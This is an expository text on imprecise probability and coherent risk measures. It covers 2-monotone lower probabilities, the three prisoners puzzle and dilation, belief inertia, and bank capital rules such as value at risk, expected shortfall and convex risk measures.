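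De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008), in *n-Monotone exact functionals*, credit Walley with showing that the natural extension of a 2-monotone lower probability is its Choquet integral. They prove that a lower expectation on all gambles is comonotonic additive exactly when it satisfies the 2-monotonicity inequality for the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two gambles. The natural extension is therefore the only comonotonic additive extension of a 2-monotone lower probability.

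It is also easier to check that a function is 2-monotone than that it is a lower probability. On three states, every lower probability is 2-monotone. On six states, checking 2-monotonicity takes 240 inequalities, one for each pair of states and each subset of the other four states, while checking that a function is a lower probability takes 7,006.

### What these classes leave out

Many sets of probabilities have lower probabilities that are not 2-monotone. Halpern's example has four states, a, b, c and d, and two measures. One gives each state 1/4, and the other gives a and c 1/2 each. The events "a or b" and "b or c" both have lower probability 1/2, and b has lower probability 0. 2-monotonicity requires "a, b or c" to have a lower probability of at least 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1, but the first measure gives it only 3/4.

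The Choquet integral then gives the wrong expectation. Tickets on "a or b" and "b or c" together pay 1 on a, 2 on b and 1 on c. Their combined expectation is 1 under both measures, but adding the layers gives 3/4 + 0 = 3/4. This is less than the sum of the two tickets' separate values, so the Choquet integral is not superadditive here. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) describes the Choquet integral as only a lower bound on the natural extension in general. Halpern and Pucella write that Schmeidler proved the two equal for arbitrary non-additive probabilities, but this example shows that the equality needs a condition such as 2-monotonicity.

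Ordinary information can have this effect. Denœux takes an example from Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice. Each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the second result may depend on the first in an unknown way. The lower probability of two heads is 0, because the second toss may always differ from the first. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, because the second toss may always copy the first. These add up to 1/2, but the inequality requires at least 1. So a belief function cannot express that two events have known probabilities but an unknown dependence.

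The restriction can still be worth accepting because it makes the arithmetic simpler. According to *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), Larry Wasserman noted in 1990 that belief functions suit robust Bayesian inference, where a statistician who cannot settle on one prior distribution uses a set of them. Grabisch and Lorenzini use belief functions for players who must agree on how to divide a gain before they know its size. Each player has a separate belief function and uses it to rank the proposed contracts by their Choquet integrals.

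### Possibility measures

The witness's three sets are nested, since "blue" lies inside "blue or green", which lies inside the set of all colours. When the sets are nested, the plausibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the plausibilities of A and B. For example, "green or red" has plausibility 0.5, the larger of 0.5 and 0.2. An upper probability with this property is called a possibility measure, and Lotfi Zadeh built a theory of uncertainty on such measures. The plausibilities of the single states, here 1, 0.5 and 0.2, determine all the others, and the differences between successive values give back the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Conversely, any values between 0 and 1 whose maximum is 1 produce a nested mass function in this way. The Choquet integral of a possibility measure is an upper expectation, so it is subadditive. Halpern and Pucella characterise these integrals as the monotone,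 positively affinely homogeneous and comonotonic additive operators for which the value of a ticket on "A or B" is the larger of the values of the tickets on A and on B. If the evidence also put some weight on "red" alone, the sets would no longer be nested, and the plausibilities would still come from a belief function but would not form a possibility measure.

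## Three prisoners: learning with a lower expectation

The set of probabilities has to change when new information arrives. This update can turn an exact probability into a wide range, as in an old puzzle about three prisoners.

A fair lottery has chosen one of three prisoners, a, b and c, for a pardon, and the other two will die. The jailer knows who won. Prisoner a points out that at least one of b and c is certain to die, so naming one who will die would tell a nothing about a's own fate. The jailer agrees and truthfully answers that b will die. Prisoner a is delighted, because only a and c are left, and a's chance of living seems to have risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But the same reasoning would apply if the jailer had named c, and a's chance can't rise whichever prisoner the jailer names.

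Halpern finds the mistake in the choice of states. A list of possible winners leaves out what the jailer says, and a has learned "the jailer names b", which is more specific than "b will die". Four states are needed:

| Pardon goes to | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | α/3 |
| a | c | (1 − α)/3 |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

The number α is the probability that the jailer names b when a has won, which is the only case where the jailer has a choice. The first two rows add up to 1/3 whatever α is, so a's chance is exactly 1/3 before the jailer answers.

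The jailer names b with probability (1 + α)/3, so a's chance after that answer is α/(1 + α). After the other answer it is (1 − α)/(2 − α). If the jailer chooses by a fair coin toss (α = 1/2), both are 1/3 and a has learned nothing about his own chance. If the jailer always names b when possible (α = 1), a's chance is 1/2 after "b" and 0 after "c". The story doesn't specify α, and if we allow every value from 0 to 1, a's chance lies between 0 and 1/2 after either answer.

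### Conditioning with the operator

This calculation conditioned each measure separately, but we can also get the result from the operator alone. The conditional lower expectation of X given B, written L(X | B), is the number v for which

L(X − v if B happens, otherwise 0) = 0

Miranda uses Walley's name for this equation, the Generalised Bayes Rule. The gamble in brackets is a purchase of X at price v that the parties call off if B doesn't happen, so L(X | B) is the highest price a person would agree to now for such a purchase. Walley's updating principle requires the person to keep the same highest price for X after learning B.

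Let X pay 1 dollar if a lives, and let B be the event that the jailer names b. The called-off purchase gains 1 − v in the first state of the table, loses v in the last, and pays nothing in the other two. Its expectation is

(α/3)(1 − v) − v/3

For v between 0 and 1, this expectation is lowest at α = 0, where it equals −v/3. That is zero only if v = 0, so L(X | B) = 0. To find the upper value, we use U instead of L. The expectation is highest at α = 1, where it equals (1 − 2v)/3. That is zero only if v = 1/2, so U(X | B) = 1/2.

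If B has positive lower probability, the rule agrees with conditioning every measure. Under a measure p, the called-off purchase has expectation p(B) × (E_p(X | B) − v). If v is the infimum of the conditional expectations, none of these products is negative and some are as close to zero as we like, so the equation holds. If v is lower than the infimum by d, every product is at least d times the lower probability of B, which is positive, so the equation fails. If v is higher, some product is negative, and the equation fails again. The infimum is therefore the only solution.

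If B has lower probability 0, prices below the infimum can also solve the equation. Halpern's definition then conditions only the measures that give B a positive probability. The jailer names b with probability at least 1/3, so this case doesn't arise here.

### Dilation

Whichever answer the jailer gives, it replaces the exact value 1/3 with the range from 0 to 1/2. This is called dilation. In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) say that a set of possible findings dilates an event if, after every finding, the event's interval contains its earlier interval and extends past it. I. J. Good discussed an example in 1974, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation is quite general.

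It comes from superadditivity. Let V be the gamble that pays the later value of X, namely L(X | B) if the jailer's answer is B. Then

L(X) ≥ L(V)

1. For each answer B, the called-off purchase of X at the price L(X | B) has lower expectation 0, by the definition above.
2. These purchases, one for each answer, add up to X − V. By superadditivity, L(X − V) ≥ 0.
3. X is the sum of V and X − V, so by superadditivity again, L(X) ≥ L(V) + L(X − V) ≥ L(V).

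For prisoner a, V is 0 after either answer, so the inequality is 1/3 ≥ 0. With a single measure the two sides are equal, because today's expectation is the average of tomorrow's. With a set of measures they differ when different measures are worst after different answers. Here the worst measure for a has α = 0 after "b" and α = 1 after "c".

The inequality also means that the later values cannot all be above L(X), because L(V) is at least the smallest of them. Gong and Meng prove this and the corresponding result for upper probabilities, so the Generalised Bayes Rule cannot narrow an interval under every possible finding, and it never causes a sure loss.

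Other rules can do both. Dempster's rule, which divides the upper probability of "B, and a lives" by the upper probability of B, puts a's chance of survival at 1/2 after either answer. The geometric rule, which uses lower probabilities, puts it at 0 after either answer. Someone who follows Dempster's rule would sell a ticket on a's survival for 34 cents before the answer and buy it back for 49 cents afterwards, losing 15 cents whatever the jailer says. The rule in effect assumes α = 1 after "b" and α = 0 after "c", but a jailer has only one value of α.

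*Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) reports that dilation occurs only if some measure in the set makes the finding independent of the event. For the prisoners, that measure is the one with α = 1/2. If the jailer were known to favour b, with α at least 0.6, the answer "b" would raise a's chance to at least 0.375, so the interval after that answer would not contain 1/3.

### A plan rejected after every answer

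Suppose a friend of prisoner a, who knows only what a knows, can buy a ticket for 30 cents after the jailer answers. The ticket pays 1 dollar if a lives. Before the jailer answers, the friend chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation. Buying regardless of the answer has a lower expectation of 1/3 − 0.30 dollars, or about 3.3 cents. Buying either only after "b" or only after "c" has a lower expectation of −10 cents, and never buying has a lower expectation of 0. So the best plan is to buy regardless of the answer.

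Whichever answer the jailer gives, the ticket's lower value drops to 0, so buying it has a lower expectation of −30 cents and the friend refuses. A friend who foresees this would pay up to 3 cents extra to buy the ticket before hearing the answer. This can't happen with a single measure, because free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as Good proved in 1967. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), conditioning is the only way to update a single probability so that later choices match earlier plans.

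The friend could ignore the answer and keep the prior probabilities. Halpern notes that Grünwald and Halpern (2004) found circumstances where this is best, and the friend would do better this way by the original standard. Another option is an update that carries over payoffs from the branches not taken. This update comes up later with the planning agent.

Another response is to change the set of probabilities. De Cooman (2010), in *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP*, gives a theorem that makes the inequality an equality for models built step by step, with a separate set of probabilities for what happens next in each situation. For the prisoners, such a model would let the jailer name b with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3, and a's chance after each answer could be anything from 0 to 1/2, chosen separately. The friend would then never reverse a plan. But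 a's chance before the answer would also range from 0 to 1/2, so the model would no longer include the fact that the lottery was fair.

Economists have recently studied when this loss is zero. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers an official who decides whether to approve a policy after seeing data from a study elsewhere. In the study population the policy's effect is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect at home differs from that by at most 1. The official also believes that the effect at home is zero on average, so approving whatever the data show has an expectation of exactly 0. Suppose the data indicate the right sign 90 per cent of the time. Approval then has a lower expectation of −2.4 after a negative result, from the prior with the largest effects, and 0.8 after a positive result, from the prior with the smallest. The two results are equally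 likely, so the lower expectation after seeing the data averages −0.8.

If the official drops the belief that the average is zero, both sides equal −1. Lim proves a general version for sets whose measures all give the data the same probabilities. Today's set and tomorrow's sets match if and only if the official has fixed probabilities for groups of possibilities that the data don't distinguish, and a separate set of distributions within each group. Lim concludes that decision makers should judge actions by their later worst cases only when this condition holds. The theorem doesn't cover the three prisoners, because the measures there give different probabilities to the jailer naming b.

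### Is dilation reasonable?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010, using a similar case with a painted coin, that dilation is a defect in the theory. He reasoned that if you know your opinion will be "between 0 and 1/2" whatever you learn, you should already hold that opinion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects replies from James Joyce, Bradley and Steele, and others. Each measure in the set satisfies White's principle. With α = 1, for instance, a's chance is 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, which averages to 1/3. The intervals after the two answers are equal, but the sets of measures behind them are different. Gong and Meng relate the two answers explicitly. If a's chance after "b" is x, then after "c" it is (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x). The possible pairs form a curve that does not include (0, 0), so reading the two intervals as "a might have no chance either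 way" combines two different jailers.

In the committee picture, the members agree that the lottery was fair but disagree about the jailer's habits. They all start at 1/3 and disagree after the answer, though none of them has made a mistake. On this view, they disagree because the jailer's habits, which didn't matter before the answer, now do.

Whether the wider interval is a loss depends on what it stands for. Gong and Meng think dilation is troubling if the interval is an estimate of a true probability, since the purpose of gathering data is to narrow it. If the ends are prices, the person just stops trading at some prices, which is coherent. They also point out that the opposite effect is just as strange, because if every possible answer would rule out the same values, a person could have ruled them out before asking. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) nevertheless treats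 dilation as a reason to study rules that narrow the interval whatever the answer.

A decision can still be clear when the interval dilates. Suppose a could swap fates with c after the jailer names b. For every α, c's chance is 1/(1 + α), which is at least 1/2, and a's is at most 1/2, so swapping is at least as good as staying. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors.

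However, dilation can conflict with the standard theory of belief revision, named AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which requires that learning something consistent with your beliefs only adds to them. Coussement, De Cooman and De Vos (2025), in *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change*, apply this theory to the gambles a person accepts. In their version, learning B makes the person indifferent between any two gambles that pay the same whenever B happens. They find that most of the AGM axioms still hold, but the two that require such learning only to add to beliefs can fail, and they attribute the failure to dilation. For example, buying the ticket for 30 cents was acceptable to the friend before the jailer named b but not afterwards, even though the friend already thought that answer possible. All the axioms hold in classical logic and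 for a single system of conditional probabilities.

### Ninety-nine tosses that teach nothing

Halpern considers a different weakness more serious. A coin's probability of landing heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the tosses are independent. The coin lands heads 66 times in 99 tosses. The set contains one measure for each possibility, and under each measure the earlier tosses don't affect the next one. So after conditioning on these tosses, the probability of heads on the hundredth is still either 1/3 or 2/3.

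The evidence for a bias of 2/3 is overwhelming, because the sequence is 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as probable under that bias as under 1/3. A person with a single measure who started by giving the 2/3 bias a probability of one in a million would now be almost certain of it. Conditioning the set, however, uses the data only to remove measures that gave the data probability 0. With this method, one toss would determine the bias if the coin had either two heads or two tails, but no number of tosses would be enough if the possible biases were 0.005 and 0.995.

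Adding every possible prior over the two coins doesn't help. Some prior gives the 2/3 coin a probability of only one in 8.6 billion, and under that prior the two coins are about equally likely after the 99 tosses. Under more extreme priors, the 1/3 coin remains more likely. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also concludes that a person who starts in complete ignorance cannot learn by the Generalised Bayes Rule.

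Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting with no opinion, and noted that nearly uninformative priors can still give useful results. In the coin example, if every prior gives each coin a probability of at least 1/1000, then after the 99 tosses the lower probability of heads is within a ten-millionth of 2/3. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. The imprecise Dirichlet model, introduced with the contamination model, also learns, because each of its measures spreads belief over all biases. With s = 3, it gives heads on the next toss a probability between 66/102 and 69/102, or about 0.65 to 0.68.

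### Dropping measures that predicted badly

The other repairs change the updating rule. Halpern describes one that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used in 2005. It fixes a number q between 0 and 1 and conditions only the measures that gave the observation at least q times the highest probability any measure gave it. With q = 1, only the measures that gave the observation the highest probability remain, as in maximum likelihood estimation. For the coin, any q above one in 8.6 billion removes the 1/3 measure, and the next toss has probability 2/3 of landing heads. If the bias could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3 and q is 0.1, only biases from about 0.56 to 0.67 remain after the 66 heads. A larger q speeds up learning but makes it more likely that the true measure is removed.

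The repair works less well for the prisoners. The jailer names b with probability (1 + α)/3, which is at most 2/3, so the rule keeps the measures with α at least 2q − 1. If q is 1/2 or less, it keeps all of them, and a's chance dilates as before. If q is 0.9, it keeps only those with α at least 0.8, and a's chance after "b" is between 0.44 and 0.5. By symmetry, it is the same after "c". Since a's chance beforehand was 1/3, a person who trades on these values faces a sure loss. The same is true for every q above 3/4. After either answer, the rule favors measures on which the jailer has a habit of giving that answer. Learning about a coin this way makes sense after 99 tosses, but a single answer is very weak evidence about the jailer's habits.

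A related approach keeps every hypothesis but ranks them. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes complete ignorance as "too sticky" under the Generalised Bayes Rule and replaces that rule with one based on relative likelihood, which gives the best-supported hypothesis the value 1. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, derive a more general version from axioms. Their rule multiplies a prior possibility by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that the largest is 1. Both rules produce possibility measures, like the one that described the witness's nested evidence. For the coin, starting from ignorance, the 2/3 bias gets possibility 1 and the 1/3 bias gets about one in 8.6 billion, which is its upper probability.

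Many practical methods rebuild the set around a new estimate each time data arrive. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) shows that this can also reverse plans. Suppose the probability of a good state lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a signal arrives that is four times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. Conditioning every measure gives a range from 0.63 to 0.90. A forecaster who instead rebuilds the set around the updated estimate of 0.8 might use 0.7 to 0.9. A bet that wins 1 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one has a lower expectation of 0.26 over the first range and 0.40 over the second. If the alternative is a sure 0.30, the forecaster plans beforehand to take the sure amount but ends up taking the bet.

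Yanç also proves that no rule of this kind can keep the set imprecise, match the conditioning of every measure, and let the set shrink toward a single probability strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the rule is continuous and that evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can point in any direction. With two states, the result follows because conditioning multiplies the odds of the good state by the same factor under every measure. The odds start at 7 to 3 at the top of the range and 3 to 7 at the bottom, a ratio of about 5.4, and this ratio stays the same after any amount of evidence. The range can therefore close in on 0 or 1, as it does for the coin when neither bias starts with a negligible prior, but not on a value such as 0.6.

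## A bank that must hold capital against losses

A lower expectation can also determine how much capital a bank must hold. The bank's position is a gamble X, whose value in each scenario is the bank's profit or loss over the coming period. A supervisor decides which positions are acceptable. The capital requirement ρ(X) is the smallest sure amount the bank must add to X to make it acceptable.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms for such requirements and called a rule that obeys all four a coherent risk measure. If we write L(X) for −ρ(X), each axiom becomes a familiar one for lower expectations.

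| Axiom for the capital requirement | The same axiom for L = −ρ | Name |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y) | Superadditivity |
| ρ(cX) = cρ(X) for c ≥ 0 | L(cX) = cL(X) for c ≥ 0 | Positive homogeneity |
| ρ(X + k) = ρ(X) − k | L(X + k) = L(X) + k | Constant additivity |
| If Y pays at least as much as X everywhere, ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(X) | Under the same condition, L(Y) ≥ L(X) | Monotonicity |

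So L is a lower expectation by the representation theorem. The capital requirement is −L(X) = U(−X), the largest expected loss over a set of probability measures. The cone K from the theorem's proof is the set of acceptable positions. Supervisors can read each measure as a stress test that weights the scenarios differently.

*Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2002) reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about prices. A bank that asks for a payment to take on X is in effect selling −X for that payment, so the lowest payment it would accept is its lowest selling price for −X, which is U(−X).

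### Value at risk

Banks have long used a different measure, value at risk. At the 95 per cent level, a position is acceptable if its probability of losing money is at most 5 per cent. The test requires a reference probability P, which banks usually estimate from past data.

Suppose a bank makes two independent loans. Each loses 100 with probability 4 per cent and otherwise breaks even. Either loan alone needs no capital, because 4 per cent is below the limit. But the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so the pair needs capital. With 100 in reserve, the bank runs short only if both fail, which has probability 0.16 per cent. The pair therefore needs 100, while the separate requirements add up to 0. L is −100 for the pair and 0 for each loan, so superadditivity fails.

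A single loan of 200 with the same 4 per cent chance of failure needs no capital, and neither do two loans that always fail together. Value at risk thus penalises the bank for spreading its lending over independent borrowers. It also takes no account of the size of unlikely losses, so a loan that loses a million with probability 4 per cent needs no capital either.

The problem arises whenever two events each have a probability within the limit but the probability that at least one occurs exceeds it (Föllmer and Weber, 2015, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*). With more positions, value at risk can even lead to a sure loss (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2002). Suppose there are 25 equally likely scenarios and 25 positions, each of which loses 100 in a different scenario. Each position loses money with probability 4 per cent, so a bank that relies on value at risk would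 take on each one for a fee of 1. If it takes on all 25, it collects 25 in fees and loses 100 whatever happens.

Value at risk satisfies the other three axioms. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* defines a weaker condition, 2-coherence, which applies the coherence test to prices two at a time. Value at risk at the 95 per cent level satisfies this condition, so its inconsistencies appear only when the bank combines several trades. They disappear if all profits and losses are jointly normal, because L is then the average minus 1.645 standard deviations, a kind of rule already shown to be superadditive.

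### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (also called conditional value at risk) at the 95 per cent level is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases. For one loan, these are the 4 per cent in which it fails and 1 per cent in which it does not, so the requirement is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. For the pair, they are the 0.16 per cent in which both loans fail and 4.84 per cent in which exactly one does, so the requirement is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2.

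| Position | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans of 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

Expected shortfall is a coherent risk measure. Its set of probabilities contains every measure that gives each event at most 1/0.05 = 20 times its probability under P, which means that its density with respect to P is at most 20. The worst of these measures for one loan raises the probability of failure from 4 to 80 per cent, which gives an expected loss of 80.

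No measure in the set is worst for both loans at once. Such a measure would make each loan fail with probability 80 per cent, so both would fail together with probability at least 60 per cent, but the set allows that event a probability of at most 20 × 0.16 = 3.2 per cent. The worst measure for the pair gives two failures probability 3.2 per cent and exactly one failure the remaining 96.8 per cent, so the expected loss is 6.4 + 96.8 = 103.2.

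Expected shortfall is also additive for comonotonic positions, so it is a Choquet integral, like the expectation for the unreliable witness. Föllmer and Weber report that, for a continuous reference measure, averages of expected shortfalls at different levels are the only coherent risk measures that are additive in this way and depend only on the distribution of profits and losses. The contamination operator, 0.8 times the average plus 0.2 times the minimum, has this form with the sign reversed, because the average is minus the expected shortfall over all cases and the minimum is minus its limit as the share of worst cases shrinks to zero.

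In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk at 99 per cent with expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent, for which the density limit is 40, as the measure of trading losses for banks that use their own models. National regulators adopt the committee's standards at different dates. For normally distributed losses with mean zero, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters most for positions with rare, large losses. The Basel formula for ordinary loans at banks that use internal credit ratings still uses value at risk, at 99.9 per cent. Supervisors also still test trading models by counting how often losses exceed value at risk.

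Expected shortfall is harder to test in this way. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters the best average score for reporting its true value. If two positions have the same value of an elicitable risk measure, a coin toss between them must have that value too. Expected shortfall violates this condition. For example, a position that pays nothing and one that loses 100 with probability 1 per cent and gains 25 otherwise both have an expected shortfall of 0 at the 95 per cent level. If a fair coin decides which one the bank gets, the worst 5 per cent of cases consist of a 0.5 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 4.5 per cent chance of losing nothing, so the expected shortfall is 10.

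Föllmer and Weber note that researchers disagree about whether a risk measure must be elicitable to be testable. A risk measure can be both elicitable and coherent only if it is an expectile, which is the amount of capital at which the expected shortage, multiplied by a fixed factor, equals the expected surplus.

### Large positions

Positive homogeneity implies that if a position is acceptable, so is any multiple of it, however large. Föllmer and Weber call this questionable from a financial point of view. Pelessoni and Vicig give the usual reason, liquidity, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*. A bank that has to sell a large holding at once may get a lower price per share than it would for a small one.

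Under one rule, capital grows in proportion to the holding up to a certain size and faster beyond it. Suppose one block of shares needs 10 of capital and can lose at most 40, and each further block needs 25. Two blocks then need 35 instead of the 20 that proportional growth would give. The requirement for t blocks is the larger of 10t and 25t − 15. The first is the expected loss under one probability measure. The second is the expected loss under a more pessimistic measure, minus a fixed deduction of 15 that matters less as the holding grows.

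A capital requirement that grows faster than the position can be unreasonable. For example, a requirement of 10t² for t blocks would be 250 for five blocks, which can lose at most 200.

To allow for such cases, Föllmer and Schied, and independently several other authors, replaced superadditivity and positive homogeneity in 2002 with a single weaker axiom, concavity. For every weight w between 0 and 1,

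L(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≥ wL(X) + (1 − w)L(Y)

If L is concave, constant additive and monotone, then −L is a convex risk measure. Every lower expectation is concave. For any weight λ between 0 and 1, superadditivity gives L(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≥ L(λX) + L((1−λ)Y), and the right side equals λL(X) + (1−λ)L(Y) by homogeneity.

For a concave operator L that gives the zero gamble the value 0, homogeneity and superadditivity are equivalent. If L is superadditive, then L(2X) ≥ 2L(X). Since X is the average of 2X and the zero gamble, concavity gives L(2X) ≤ 2L(X), so the two sides are equal. The same argument works for other multiples. Conversely, if L is homogeneous, then L(X + Y) is twice the value L gives to the average of X and Y, and by concavity this is at least L(X) + L(Y).

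In betting terms, a person who accepts X and Y must now accept any average of them, such as half of each, but need not accept X + Y. Some critics of the betting argument rejected the requirement to accept such sums.

### Adding a penalty to the theorem

Concave operators have a representation theorem too. For gambles on a finite set of states,

L(X) = min over all probability measures p of [E_p(X) + α(p)]

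Here α(p) is a penalty, which can be infinite. If L assigns 0 to the zero gamble, penalties are never negative and at least one measure has penalty 0. Föllmer and Weber describe the measures with finite penalties as plausible models that the person takes more or less seriously.

The earlier proof needs only a few changes. Let K again be the collection of gambles with values of 0 or more. K is still convex but may not be a cone. For each measure p, let α(p) be the negative of the lowest expectation of any gamble in K under p, or infinity if these expectations have no lower bound.

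1. For any gamble X, X − L(X) has value 0 and so belongs to K. Its expectation under p is therefore at least −α(p), which gives L(X) ≤ E_p(X) + α(p).
2. X₀ − L(X₀) lies on the boundary of K, so the hyperplane argument and monotonicity again give a probability measure p.
3. Under this p, X₀ − L(X₀) has the lowest expectation in K, which is −α(p). So L(X₀) = E_p(X₀) + α(p).

If L is also homogeneous, K is a cone, and the lowest expectation over a cone is either 0 or unbounded below. Every penalty is therefore 0 or infinite, and the measures with penalty 0 form the set in the original theorem. Pelessoni and Vicig prove a version that, like the bettor's theory, applies to any list of gambles, provided the list contains the zero gamble. They call these prices convex previsions.

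In 2006, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini characterised the preferences of people who choose in this way, which economists call variational preferences. They weakened the certainty independence axiom of Gilboa and Schmeidler. Suppose we mix each of two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion. Under the weaker axiom, changing the sure outcome cannot reverse the ranking of the mixtures, but changing the proportion can.

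Suppose that, for the bag with 30 red marbles, a person considers 35 blue marbles most plausible and penalizes the measure that gives blue probability a by 10(a − 0.35)². For stakes of up to 7 dollars, a bet that pays t dollars on blue is then worth 0.35t − t²/40, and the same bet on red is worth 0.3t. At 1 dollar, blue is worth 0.325 and red 0.30, so the person bets on blue. At 4 dollars, blue is worth 1.00 and red 1.20, so the person bets on red and shows Ellsberg's pattern. Maxmin expected utility rules out this reversal, because each 1-dollar bet is a mixture of one quarter of the matching 4-dollar bet and three quarters of a sure payoff of zero.

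### The entropic operator

The best-known concave operator that is not homogeneous is

L(X) = −ln E[exp(−X)]

where E is the expectation under a reference measure P. The penalty for a measure p is its relative entropy, the sum over all states of p(s) ln(p(s)/P(s)). This is 0 when p equals P and grows as the two move apart.

Let X pay 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

| Units of X | Probability of heads under the worst measure | Expected payoff | Penalty | Value |
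|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.238 | 0.328 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.603 | 0.675 |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

For small stakes, the value is close to the expected payoff. One unit is worth about 0.57, but two units are worth only about 0.67, so both homogeneity and superadditivity fail. No number of units is worth more than ln 2, about 0.693, because that is the penalty for the measure under which the coin always lands tails.

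The combined value of two bets depends on how they are related. Two units on the same coin are worth 0.67. Units on two independent coins are worth 1.13, exactly the sum of their separate values, because the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. One unit on heads and one on tails of the same coin always pay 2 in total, so together they are worth 2.

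A person with these prices must therefore revise them as holdings change. After buying one unit, the person should pay only about 0.11 for a second. Buying both at the original price would cost 1.13, more than the pair is worth to the person, but it would not be a sure loss, since the coin may pay 4. In general, convex previsions avoid sure loss because at least one measure has penalty 0, and under that measure every gamble's expectation is at least its price.

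The operator can also be interpreted without penalties, as the sure amount that is as good as X for someone with the single measure P and the utility function −exp(−x). Such sure amounts satisfy constant additivity only if the utility function is linear or of this exponential kind, a result that Föllmer and Weber trace to de Finetti's work of 1931. The operator can thus fail to be homogeneous because of attitudes to large amounts of money as easily as because of doubts about probabilities.

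### The case for homogeneity

Artzner and colleagues had already considered liquidity in 1999, arguing that a bank should include the effect of its own sales when it calculates what a position will pay. In the share example, suppose the first block loses 10 in the bad scenario and the second loses 25, because selling the first has pushed the price down. The two blocks then lose 35 instead of 20, so a worst-case requirement is 35, the same as under the convex rule. Homogeneity still holds, because the larger holding's payoff is not twice the smaller one's. This defence works when the bank can predict how the market will react to its sales. When it cannot, a convex measure still requires more capital per share for large holdings.

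Homogeneity also makes capital independent of the currency unit. If we apply the entropic formula to the coin bet in cents, which pays 0 or 200, the value is 0.69 cents, compared with 57 cents when we work in dollars. To avoid this, the formula needs a parameter γ that changes with the unit:

ρ(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)]

A convex risk measure can depend on a number that determines which losses count as large. Someone who defends convex measures can argue that a measure should depend on such a number, because 100 million is a large loss for some banks and a small one for others.

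A more serious problem is that without superadditivity a bank can reduce its capital by dividing itself up. Take γ = 0.01 and the loans from before. A loan of 100 needs 6.6 of capital and a loan of 200 needs 22.8. If the bank splits the larger loan equally between two subsidiaries, they need only 13.3 in total, although the loan is just as risky. With 100 subsidiaries the total falls to 8.1, close to the expected loss of 8. A supervisor who uses a convex measure therefore has to apply it to the whole group. Under a coherent measure, splitting up never reduces the total.

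Walley's theory avoids the problem of large stakes by measuring payoffs in linear utility. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) keeps payoffs in money and replaces the betting rules for multiples and sums with a closure operator, a more general rule that takes the gambles a person already accepts and derives which others they must accept. The usual rules are one such operator, and others can accommodate the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries with known odds that expected utility cannot explain.

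### When the reference measure is itself uncertain

Expected shortfall allows measures other than P, but only those within its density limit. If P is badly wrong, the true measure may be outside the set. This can happen with the loans, since banks often know the failure rate of each kind of loan better than the chance that several fail together.

Suppose each loan fails with probability 4 per cent, the failures may be dependent, and both loans fail with probability d. The pair's expected shortfall at the 95 per cent level is then 100 + 2,000d for d up to 3 per cent and 160 beyond that. If the failures are independent, it is 103.2. If the bank allows for every d from 0 to 4 per cent and takes the largest requirement, it must hold 160, the same as for a single loan of 200. The rule is still coherent, because taking the largest of several coherent requirements amounts to combining their sets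 of measures.

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023) study risk measures that take two inputs, a loss and a set of plausible probabilities, and give axioms that characterise the worst-case and coherent versions. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, classify all coherent risk measures by the upper probabilities they assign to events. For expected shortfall at the 95 per cent level, an event's upper probability is 20 times its reference probability, up to a maximum of 1. Any other coherent risk measure with these upper probabilities requires no more capital than expected shortfall, because none of its probability measures can have a density above 20 relative to the reference probability.

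*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines expected shortfall with sets of probabilities in classifiers, programs that predict which category a case belongs to. For each new case, the program finds similar training examples and keeps every distribution over the categories that explains them nearly as well as the best one. The set is large when there are few similar examples. The program then chooses the prediction that minimizes the expected excess of the loss over a threshold, calculated under the worst distribution in the set.

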